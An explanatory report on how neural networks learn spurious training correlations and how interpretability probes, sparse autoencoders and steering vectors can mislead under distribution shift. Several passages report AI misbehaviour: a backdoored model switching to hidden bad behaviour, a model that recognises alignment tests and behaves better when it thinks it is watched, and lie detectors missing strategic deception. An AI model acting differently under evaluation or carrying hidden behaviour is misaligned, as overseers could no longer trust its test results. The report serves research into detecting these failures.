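# Internal representations that encode training correlations and break under distribution shift

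## Representations, features and correlations that break

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The network can also learn coincidental correlations in those examples. If nearly every training photograph of a duck also shows a pond, a network can fit the labels by responding to ducks, to ponds, or to some mixture of the two, and the photographs provide little basis for favouring one of these over the others. A network that relies on ponds may then fail to recognise a duck on a lawn. The same correlation can mislead researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. A researcher who finds a "duck detector" inside a network has usually found it using the same kind of photograph, so the detector may be responding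 partly or entirely to ponds.

### What a network computes

A network processes an input in stages, or layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. For example, a toy bird classifier with just two activations in its last layer before the output might give (1, 1) for a duck on a pond and (−1, −1) for a sparrow in a field. Real layers are much wider. BERT, a language model from 2018, uses 768 numbers for each word or piece of a word.

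A feature is a property of the input that the activations respond to, such as "contains water" or, in a language model, "is true". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), instead uses the word for the geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept. This report calls the property a feature and its encoding a direction, because the encoding may not always track the property.

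A direction is a vector in the space of activations. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, measures how far an activation points along a direction. Suppose the toy classifier's first number tracks the bird and its second tracks the background. The direction for water is then (0, 1). A duck on a lawn has activations (1, −1), so the dot product is −1, which means no water. A direction can also combine several numbers in the layer, as (0.6, 0.8) does. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that networks encode features along directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

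The readout is the set of weights that turns the last representation into an output. With readout weights (3, 0), the toy classifier multiplies the bird number by 3, ignores the background, and outputs "waterbird" whenever the result is positive.

In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions. Three features can share two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but the directions then overlap. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation's dot product with that feature's direction is 1, but its dot product with each of the other two directions is −0.5 instead of 0. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues caution that it remains a hypothesis in large language models, since such neurons can also arise when a network has more dimensions than it needs.

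### How researchers read the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to a network's activations. To build one for water, the researcher runs a thousand photos through the network, records the activations, labels each photo "water" or "no water", and finds the weights that best predict the label. If the probe does well on new photos, the activations contain information that predicts the label. However, the probe may be responding to something that merely accompanies the intended property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. Later layers may also never use the information the probe detects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a network that ignores the feature.

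A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary. If the columns of a matrix $D$ hold the directions and $z$ lists how much of each to use, training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

on average over many activations. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other penalises the total size of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. One well-known latent, from an SAE that researchers at the company Anthropic trained on a language model, corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

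A person or another model names a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most and describing what they share. So labels are used here too, but later than with a probe. The penalty on $z$ is another complication because it can merge or split features that tend to occur together.

### Core features, spurious features and kinds of shift

Now give the bird classifier a realistic flaw in its training data: 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear against water, and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. The bird is the core feature, the one that defines the task. The background is a spurious feature, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, describe as one that correlates with the label in training but does not predict it in the groups of examples where the pattern fails. (The standard test case,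 the Waterbirds dataset of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, has this structure.)

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature is spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in later use. By that definition, the background is spurious only if the bird leaves some doubt about the label, for example because it is small or half hidden. This is often the case in practice, so training can favor using the background even when the bird is in view.

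A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and later data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate two kinds. In a diversity shift, inputs of a new sort appear: photos from an infrared camera, or, for a language model, questions in an unfamiliar wording. In a correlation shift the ingredients are all familiar and only their combinations change. Write $p$ for probabilities in the training data, $q$ for probabilities in the later data, $y$ for the label and $z$ for the value of a feature that does not define the task. For a feature with a few distinct values, all present in both datasets, the measure of correlation shift that Ye and colleagues propose comes to

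$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_z \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y \left|\,p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\,\right|$$

Suppose half the photos in each dataset show water, and in the later dataset the background is unrelated to the bird. For each background, the probability of "waterbird" changes by 0.45 (from 0.95 or 0.05 to 0.5), and so does that of "landbird". The inner sum is 0.9 and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.45. If the pattern reverses, so that 95 per cent of waterbirds stand on land, $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.9. The diversity measure is half the total probability, summed over both datasets, of values found in only one of them. It reaches its maximum of 1 if every photo in the later dataset is replaced with an infrared one.

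Real shifts can mix the two. Ye and colleagues estimated a noticeable correlation shift between ImageNet, a large photo collection, and ImageNet-V2, a later variant that looks practically the same to a person. The distinction still matters when interpreting experiments. A probe that fails on infrared photos may have received activations unlike any it was fitted to, but if it fails on photos of ducks on lawns, it has probably been responding to ponds.

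### Three places where the correlation can lodge

Let $b$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $w$ be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The training correlation between $b$ and $w$ can appear in the network's representation, in its readout, or outside the network in a researcher's probe or label. The table gives a toy example of each.

| Where the correlation lodges | What the network computes | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | What would repair it |
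|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A single number, $b + w$; a positive value gives "waterbird" | 2: "waterbird" | 0: the same as a landbird on water | Retraining the earlier layers |
| Readout | $b$ and $w$ separately; output from $b + 3w$ | 4: "waterbird" | −2: "landbird" | New readout weights |
| Researcher's probe | $b$ and $w$ separately; output from $3b$; the "waterbird" probe reads $w$ | Network 3, probe 1: both "waterbird" | Network 3: "waterbird"; probe −1: "landbird" | A new probe |

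In the top row, the two features are entangled. No readout can distinguish a duck on a lawn from a sparrow by a pond, because both are represented as 0. In the middle row, the network encodes the bird well but weights the background too heavily. In the bottom row, the network has no fault but the researcher misinterprets it, just as they would if they found a latent that responds to water and named it "waterbird".

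These cases look the same on the original photos where bird and background agree. There $b = w$, so any weighted sum $\alpha b + \beta w$ equals $(\alpha + \beta)b$, which has the correct sign whenever the weights have a positive total. Collecting more photos of this kind therefore cannot separate the candidates. The five per cent of photos where bird and background disagree could, but they have little effect on average performance, and the model with the better average may even be the one using the wrong rule. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate this with two models on a small dataset whose correlation reverses at test time. The model that classifies every training point correctly gets every test point wrong, while the one that misses two training points gets every test point right.

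Each case occurs in real networks. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, both predicted the label perfectly. One feature was always much easier to decode from the trained network than the other. The other was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training, so training had weakened its encoding, though it had seldom erased it. Kirichenko and colleagues found a problem in the readout. Their networks made poor predictions for birds on the wrong background, but a new last layer, fitted on balanced photos, recovered much of the lost accuracy. The two results concern different datasets and do not conflict, but they mean that a wrong output is poor evidence of whether the fault lies in the representation or the readout.

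*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a researcher's tool can rely on a correlation that breaks. The researchers examined probes meant to detect whether a language model's statement is true. They suspected that some probes respond to whether the model has followed its instructions, since true statements usually also follow instructions. To test this, they gave the model the sum 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets, and paired a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". A probe for truth should score "(13)" higher. Many existing probes turned out to track instruction compliance or something else that usually accompanies truth.

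### From shortcut learning to interpretation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term shortcut learning for cases in which a network adopts a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. In machine learning, the problem has also been called dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. Psychologists knew of the problem before computer scientists did. The paper recounts an experiment in which rats, which have poor colour vision, seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint.

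"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" takes most of its examples from vision. Image classifiers recognised cows on grass but missed them on beaches. A system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. In a toy experiment, a network learned to sort stars from moons using training images in which each shape appeared only in particular corners. It classified new images of the same kind well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. At least three rules fitted the original images (shape, position and the number of white pixels), and only images that broke the pattern could show which one the network had learned.

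Language models also rely on spurious correlations. BERT did better than chance at picking the right argument in one dataset by detecting the word "not". *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that larger models, including GPT-4o, associate sentence structures with subject areas, sometimes strongly enough to override what a prompt means. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) documents 124 spurious correlations in models that handle both images and text, such as one between ski poles and skiing that leads models to label a person walking with poles as skiing.

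One remedy is to look inside the network as well as at its outputs. Early attempts used heatmaps that mark the pixels behind a prediction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a heatmap for one photo can look sensible even when the network relies on a shortcut, because not every photo contains the misleading cue.

Work on language models showed that the interpretation of a representation can itself fail when the dataset changes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate a given neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In the same network, the top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people taking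 documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, against 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets, so the patterns were real, but they depended on both the neuron and the dataset.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe trained to find truth in a network's representations may instead learn some correlate of truth, just as a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another may learn to detect shared words. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list findings that do not generalise and causal conclusions that go beyond the evidence among the recurring pitfalls of interpretability research.

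### Two questions and a yardstick

When a training correlation ends, the representation can break, and so can the interpretation. The representation breaks if the activations no longer encode the core feature in a form that the network, or a new readout, could use. The interpretation breaks if a probe, dictionary or label made on the old data no longer describes the network correctly on the new data. Either can happen without the other. In the bottom row of the table, the network is sound but the probe is bad. In the entangled case, describing the number as "waterbird plus water" would still be correct when the network failed.

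Many of the relevant experiments report their results as an AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For example, a waterbird probe might give three waterbirds scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two landbirds 0.5 and 0.1. The waterbird scores higher in five of the six possible waterbird-landbird pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If the probe was responding mainly to water, swapping the backgrounds might give the waterbirds, now on land, scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the landbirds, now on water, 0.9 and 0.25. Only one pair is then in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.17. A value that far below 0.5 means the scores still follow something systematic, but it is now negatively correlated with the label.

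AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a shift lowers every score by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, even though a fixed cut-off between "waterbird" and "landbird" may now be in the wrong place. A high AUROC also doesn't identify the feature that a probe has found. Barez and colleagues describe a probe with an AUROC above 0.99 at detecting when a deliberately compromised language model was about to switch to its hidden bad behaviour. The researchers who built the probe attributed its success to a gap between the two groups of activations so wide that many directions would have separated them.

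## What theory says about properties that always occur together

### Two features that agree on every example

A quantity is identifiable if the data, together with the researcher's assumptions, leave only one possible answer. If every waterbird in a set of photos is on water and every landbird is on land, the photos do not identify whether a rule depends on the bird or the background.

A fitting procedure still has to return something. Suppose a network's activations are

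$$h = a\,u + b\,v$$

where $a$ is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, $b$ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions with lengths 1 and 2. The network encodes both features separately, but the background more strongly. In training $a = b$, so the activations are always either $u+v$ or $-(u+v)$.

A researcher now wants a probe $w$ whose score, $w \cdot h$, equals $a$. The data impose only one requirement, $w\cdot(u+v) = 1$. The vector $u$ meets it and reads the bird alone. The vector $v/4$ also meets it and reads the background alone. Most fitting procedures favour the shortest vector that fits. A penalty on large weights pushes towards it, and gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, reaches it even without a penalty, since every step lies along $u+v$. The shortest vector here is

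$$w = \frac{u+v}{\|u+v\|^2} = \frac{u+v}{5}$$

with length 0.45, against 1 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v/4$. Its score on any photo is $0.2a + 0.8b$. A waterbird on land ($a=1$, $b=-1$) scores −0.6, so the probe calls it a landbird. A researcher who had set out to build a background probe would have ended up with the same vector, because the labels would have been the same. All this time the bird had a clean direction of its own, $u$, which the fit had no reason to choose.

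If the researcher then tests the probe on photos that mix birds and backgrounds evenly, it misclassifies half of them at a cut-off of zero, because the sign of the score always follows the background. Waterbirds score 1 on water and −0.6 on land, while landbirds score 0.6 on water and −1 on land. Three of the four pairings of a waterbird score with a landbird score are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Judged by AUROC alone, the probe could pass for a mediocre bird detector. A truth probe has the same problem if every true statement in its training set is also the expected answer.

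*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that no method can disentangle two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which they differ are enough in theory. In the toy case, one waterbird on land is enough because it adds a second requirement, $w\cdot(u-v)=1$, and the shortest vector that meets both requirements is $u$.

This works only if the probe must fit every example exactly. Suppose the researcher instead minimises the average squared error plus 0.1 times the squared length of $w$, a common compromise. With 1 per cent of exceptions in the data, the probe still misclassifies a waterbird on land, giving it a score of about −0.2. With 5 per cent, the score rises to about 0.4 and the probe classifies it correctly.

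### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues think that many interpretability findings fail to generalise because the evidence supports only a weaker claim than the one in the conclusion. They want researchers to specify the exact quantity they are trying to learn and show that their evidence determines it. They classify claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Association concerns whether A correlates with B, intervention concerns whether changing A changes B, and a counterfactual concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

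Their running example is refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request.

- **Association.** A researcher finds that activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal.
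- **Intervention.** The researcher overwrites the activations and the refusal rate changes. This supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).
- **Counterfactual.** The model has complied with a particular jailbreak, and the researcher wants to know what change in its activations would have made it refuse. An answer covers that one run. Extending it to other inputs takes a model of how the network's parts affect one another.

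The toy probe shows the gap between the first two rungs and a gap that remains on the second. Suppose the network's output is $3u\cdot h$, which depends only on the bird. Adding the faulty probe vector $(u+v)/5$ to the activations raises the output by 0.6, pushing it towards "waterbird" as the researcher hoped. Adding $u/5$ raises it by the same amount. The extra part, $v/5$, is perpendicular to the readout and has no effect on the output, so this experiment cannot detect it.

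A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a language model's activations to shift its behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of five traits in two models. Steering reliably moved behaviour in the intended direction, but many geometrically different vectors worked equally well, and varying the prompts did not distinguish between them. A steering vector's success is therefore weak evidence that the model encodes the trait along that vector.

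A sparse shift autoencoder, a relative of the SAE, learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. Under its assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic always changing together, as they would if all the complaints were about hotels and all the praise was about restaurants. The method then recovers quantities that reflect neither sentiment nor topic separately. The proof still holds, but the data lack the variation needed to separate the two. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

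Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often interpretability papers overreach. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This count is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings, because it depends on assigning verbs such as "encodes" to rungs of the ladder, and they accept that some of those verbs may just be the field's conventions.

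### The pragmatist reply

Some researchers answer that a working tool doesn't need such a guarantee. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal.

The main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour reappeared in roughly 8 per cent of cases. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

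Nanda and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their work on SAEs. For much of 2024 they tracked how sparsely and accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but this told them little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on a few SAE latents would generalize better out of distribution, and this was mostly false.

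Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. The faulty probe, for example, scores perfectly on any proxy task made of photos with $a=b$.

Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so scores perfectly on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal and what would happen on a different distribution. In practice, this means looking for data in which the correlated properties occur separately. Identifiability theorems also imply a need for such data. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks need less than full identification. Steering may work well enough if a block of related concepts is identifiable as a group.

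The two camps disagree less than they seem to. If the later data will keep the old correlation, the faulty probe works well as a bird detector and the pragmatists are right. If the correlation might break and examples of the break are available, testing on them will expose the problem, and a theorem adds little beyond helping researchers choose which examples to collect. The hard case is when nobody can get such examples in advance, as with models that do not exist yet. A theorem could help there, but only if its assumptions hold for the model, which is hard to check without those examples.

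### Why a classifier uses the background when the bird would do

When the training data fit several solutions, something other than the data must determine which one a model learns. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that logic alone does not establish any relationship between seen and unseen data, so every prediction about unseen data depends on structural assumptions, or inductive bias. In a neural network, much of that bias comes from the training procedure. Theorists have therefore often studied which solution gradient descent reaches when two features both predict the label.

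Two familiar reasons for a classifier to use a spurious feature are that the core feature may leave some doubt about the label and that the spurious feature may be simpler. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where neither reason applies. In these tasks, the core feature fully determines the label through a linear boundary, and the spurious feature is a separate binary input that only partly predicts the label. Classifiers trained on these tasks still used the spurious feature.

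The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Equivalently, it has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under some conditions, gradient descent converges to this classifier, given unlimited time.

In the simplest dataset, this classifier ignores the background, no matter how rare the exceptions are. Let the bird and the background each be 1 or −1, with all four combinations present. A weight of 1 on the bird and 0 on the background gives every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. Putting weight on the background would lower the scores of the exceptions, and the bird would need a larger weight to compensate.

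Real birds vary in how easy they are to recognise, and this changes the answer. Hard examples are rare, so the large group of birds on their usual background will probably contain some, but the small group of exceptions may not. Suppose the bird feature has strength 0.2 for the hardest bird in the large group and 1 for every exception. A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 5 to give the hardest example a score of 1. The weights (1.67, 0.67) also give every training example a score of at least 1, and they are the max-margin solution because their vector is much shorter (1.8 against 5). This solution relies on the background for the hard birds and on the bird for the exceptions. A hard bird on the wrong background therefore scores $0.2 \times 1.67 - 0.67 = -0.33$ and is misclassified, whereas a weight of 5 on the bird alone would classify it correctly.

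Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew and prove a general version. Let $r$ be the length of the shortest core-only weight vector that handles the exceptions, divided by the length of the one that handles all the data. If the spurious feature takes the values 1 and −1, the max-margin classifier's weight on it, $w_{\mathrm{sp}}$, satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\mathrm{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

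If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the background then lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had a score of 1. If $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero. The theorem assumes that fitting more examples requires longer weight vectors. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this on two standard image datasets but could only guess why it happens.

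The second mechanism, statistical skew, operates even in the four-combination dataset, because real training stops after a finite time. At the start, all examples affect the weights about equally, so the first steps increase the background weight in proportion to $1 - 2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions. With 5 per cent exceptions, this increase is 0.9 times that of the bird weight. Later steps would correct this, but they shrink as the fit improves. The background's share of the score falls as $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

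To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced image dataset and then duplicated the examples that followed the correlation until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new points, so the geometry of the data stayed the same, but networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious feature.

Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell cats from dogs in photos that were mostly bluish, with a few greenish ones. The tint had no correlation with the species, yet the network's accuracy dropped by 20 per cent or more when all the test photos were greenish. They traced the failure to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which a person looking at the photos would not see. Knowing which properties people can name occur together may therefore not be enough to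 anticipate a failure.

In the linear theory, bird and background are separate inputs, so neither can disappear and failures can only come from the readout. Studying whether a network learns to encode the core feature in the first place requires a model with at least one hidden layer.

### How a simple feature can hold back a complex one

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed such a network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual training method and adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples at a time. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but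 a fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ and its result is multiplied by an output weight. Training uses fresh examples at every step.

The theorem concerns training runs of about $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. That would be long enough for the network to learn XOR if the third number were absent. When it is present, the network classifies nearly all ordinary examples correctly and nearly all exceptions incorrectly, and both proportions approach 100% as $d$ grows.

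The most important assumption is that the rate of exceptions, $\varepsilon$, shrinks faster than $1/\log d$. LaBonte and Muthukumar also require small initial weights, a small learning rate, large batches and a wide enough hidden layer.

The proof follows the weights through three stages.

1. **Alignment.** In a very short opening stage, each neuron's weight on the spurious input takes on the same sign as the neuron's output weight.
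2. **Exponential growth.** The two weights now reinforce each other, and the spurious weight grows in proportion to its own size. The core weights grow at a similar relative rate, but the spurious weight gets a head start about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large. By the end of this stage the output follows the spurious feature on almost every example.
3. **Suppression.** This stage takes up most of the training. The spurious weight keeps growing, more slowly, and the core weights hardly grow at all.

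Two things limit how much the core weights change in the last stage. First, the network already fits the ordinary examples, so they barely affect the weights, because an example's effect shrinks exponentially as its score on the correct side rises. Second, although each exception still has a large effect, there are too few of them to change the core weights much.

The other lies in the neurons. A neuron can combine the first two inputs only at the bend in its response, where $w \cdot x$ crosses zero. A large spurious weight keeps $w \cdot x$ far from zero, so the neuron responds to the first two inputs linearly, if at all. A linear response to them contains no information about XOR.

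If the share of exceptions stays fixed as $d$ grows, the spurious weight can instead overshoot and then start to fall, which weakens its effect on the core weights. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. The network ended up with some neurons for the core feature and others for the spurious one, which it never fully unlearned. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for this case covers only an idealised single neuron, and they call the evidence preliminary.

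### Complexity and the slowing of core learning

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already observed much of this in the experiments in *Complexity Matters*. They generalised XOR to parity, the product of several inputs that are each 1 or −1. Products of more inputs are harder to learn, so they could set each feature's complexity separately. In a typical run, the spurious feature was a product of 4 inputs and the core feature a product of 10.

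The network learned the core feature more slowly when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with it. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning noticeably. With unlimited fresh data, though, the network eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed in 99 per cent of examples.

A short calculation, based on one of their lemmas, gives the size of the slowdown. Suppose part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, and so assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the label that this feature indicates. The ordinary examples, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data, are left with an error of $\varepsilon$. The exceptions, a share $\varepsilon$, are left with an error of $1-\varepsilon$. The total pull towards the core feature is then $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In a network that has learned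 nothing it would be ½, because every example has an error of ½. The ratio is

$$4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

When 5 per cent of examples are exceptions, the core feature gets 19 per cent of the pull it would otherwise have. With 1 per cent it gets 4 per cent, and with no exceptions it gets none. The formula assumes that the rest of the network is still close to its starting point, so it describes only the beginning of core learning. The factor $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ also appears in LaBonte and Muthukumar's growth rate for the core feature in their idealised neuron.

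Complexity matters mainly because it affects which feature the network learns faster at first. When a feature is a product of inputs, each additional input in the product shrinks the gradient on the relevant weights at the start of training by a factor of roughly the square root of the total number of inputs. A feature's strength also affects how fast the network learns it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for this in a linearised model of training: the network learns the spurious feature faster at first if that feature's strength, multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, exceeds the strength of the core feature, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of exceptions. With 5 per cent of exceptions, the spurious feature needs to be only about 11 per cent stronger than the core one.

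A network doesn't always learn the spurious feature first. Qiu and colleagues tested staircase functions, which a network learns one piece at a time, with each piece making the next easier. With these, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. When the two features agreed in only about 60 per cent of examples, the network gradually lost the spurious feature once it had learned the core one. At high levels of agreement it kept both, largely in separate neurons. This would explain why a new last layer can repair a classifier, because the layer can give less weight to the neurons for the spurious feature and more to those for the core one.

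### When the core feature is the noisier one

In all the models so far, the core feature determines the label exactly. *Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption. It uses a linear network with a narrow hidden layer as its representation and a readout on top. In training, the label equals a combination of core inputs plus random noise, and the spurious inputs equal the label plus separate noise. At test time, the spurious inputs are pure noise. The noise in the training labels could come from mislabelled photos, and the noise in the spurious training inputs from birds on an unusual background.

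Let $\eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2$ and $\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2$ be the variances of the two kinds of noise. (These have nothing to do with the learning rate above.) The predictor that minimises the training error gives the core feature a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2+\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2}$$

of the weight, and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the spurious noise 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.8. With the two values swapped it is 0.2.

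The narrow layer tends to learn this mixture instead of the two features separately, which is the entangled case or close to it. This limits how well a new readout can recover the core feature. When that feature has a small share of the mixture, the readout has to multiply the mixture by a large number to recover it, which also multiplies the noise from the spurious inputs.

Ye, Zou and Zhang prove one bound for each case. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, then after long training followed by a new readout, the test error is at most $1 + \eta_{\mathrm{core}}^2/\eta_{\mathrm{spu}}^2$ times the best possible, or 1.25 times in the first example. If the core noise is larger, the error can stay well above the best possible however long the training lasts. In the swapped example, it is at least three times the best possible, unless a further factor that depends on the learned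 weights weakens the bound.

Experiments with real image networks followed the same pattern. Ye, Zou and Zhang took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on a dataset with a spurious correlation. They then fitted new last layers to both the original and the further-trained networks, using the same data without the correlation, and compared the results. Any difference therefore reflects what the further training did to the representation.

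On Waterbirds, flipping labels created the core noise. The further training raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 1.8 percentage points when no labels were flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points when 10 per cent were. The harm began at 6 per cent, just above the spurious noise of 5 per cent. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5 but did not turn into harm. The condition seems to predict the direction of the effect better than the exact noise level at which training becomes harmful.

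The method that gives the paper its name is meant to preserve features that training on the labels would otherwise leave underdeveloped. It first extracts a set of prominent features from the pretrained network without using labels and freezes them, then trains the remaining features as usual. On Waterbirds with 10 per cent of labels flipped, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 87.6 to 92.4 per cent. With clean labels, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 95.0 to 94.5 per cent.

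### When both features survive

The models differ on what becomes of the core feature, and most of the difference comes from their assumptions.

| Model | Condition | Fate of the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (Nagarajan and colleagues) | Both features are separate inputs | Always available, but the readout also uses the spurious feature |
| XOR theorem (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | Exceptions become vanishingly rare; limited training time | Not learned |
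| XOR simulations (LaBonte and Muthukumar) and parity experiments (Qiu and colleagues) | A sufficient share of exceptions; enough time and neurons | Learned late, alongside the spurious feature |
| Narrow linear network (Ye, Zou and Zhang) | Core noise below spurious noise | Recoverable with a new readout, at a small loss |
| Narrow linear network (Ye, Zou and Zhang) | Core noise above spurious noise | Diluted in a mixture, even after unlimited training |

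The XOR theorem is consistent with the finding that networks can learn the core feature at 99 per cent agreement. The theorem covers training only up to the point where XOR alone would have been learnable, while Qiu and colleagues trained their networks for longer. Longer training helps in both of their settings, provided some exceptions remain. It does not help in the noisy linear model, because the mixture is the best predictor of the training labels in that model.

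A network can fail to learn a feature without erasing information about it. In the XOR model, the core weights stay near their small random starting values, and random weights can preserve a good deal of information about the input. This would fit Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training seldom erased the weaker feature.

If the two properties always occur together in training, nothing in these models pushes a network that has learned the spurious feature to learn the core one as well. Any encoding of the core feature must then come from elsewhere, such as the random starting weights, earlier training on other data, or another task that needs it. The last two are common in large language models, which learn to predict all kinds of text. Two properties that always agree in a researcher's dataset may have differed many times in the model's training data. The model may then encode them separately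 even though the researcher's probe cannot distinguish them, as in the example with $u$ and $v$.

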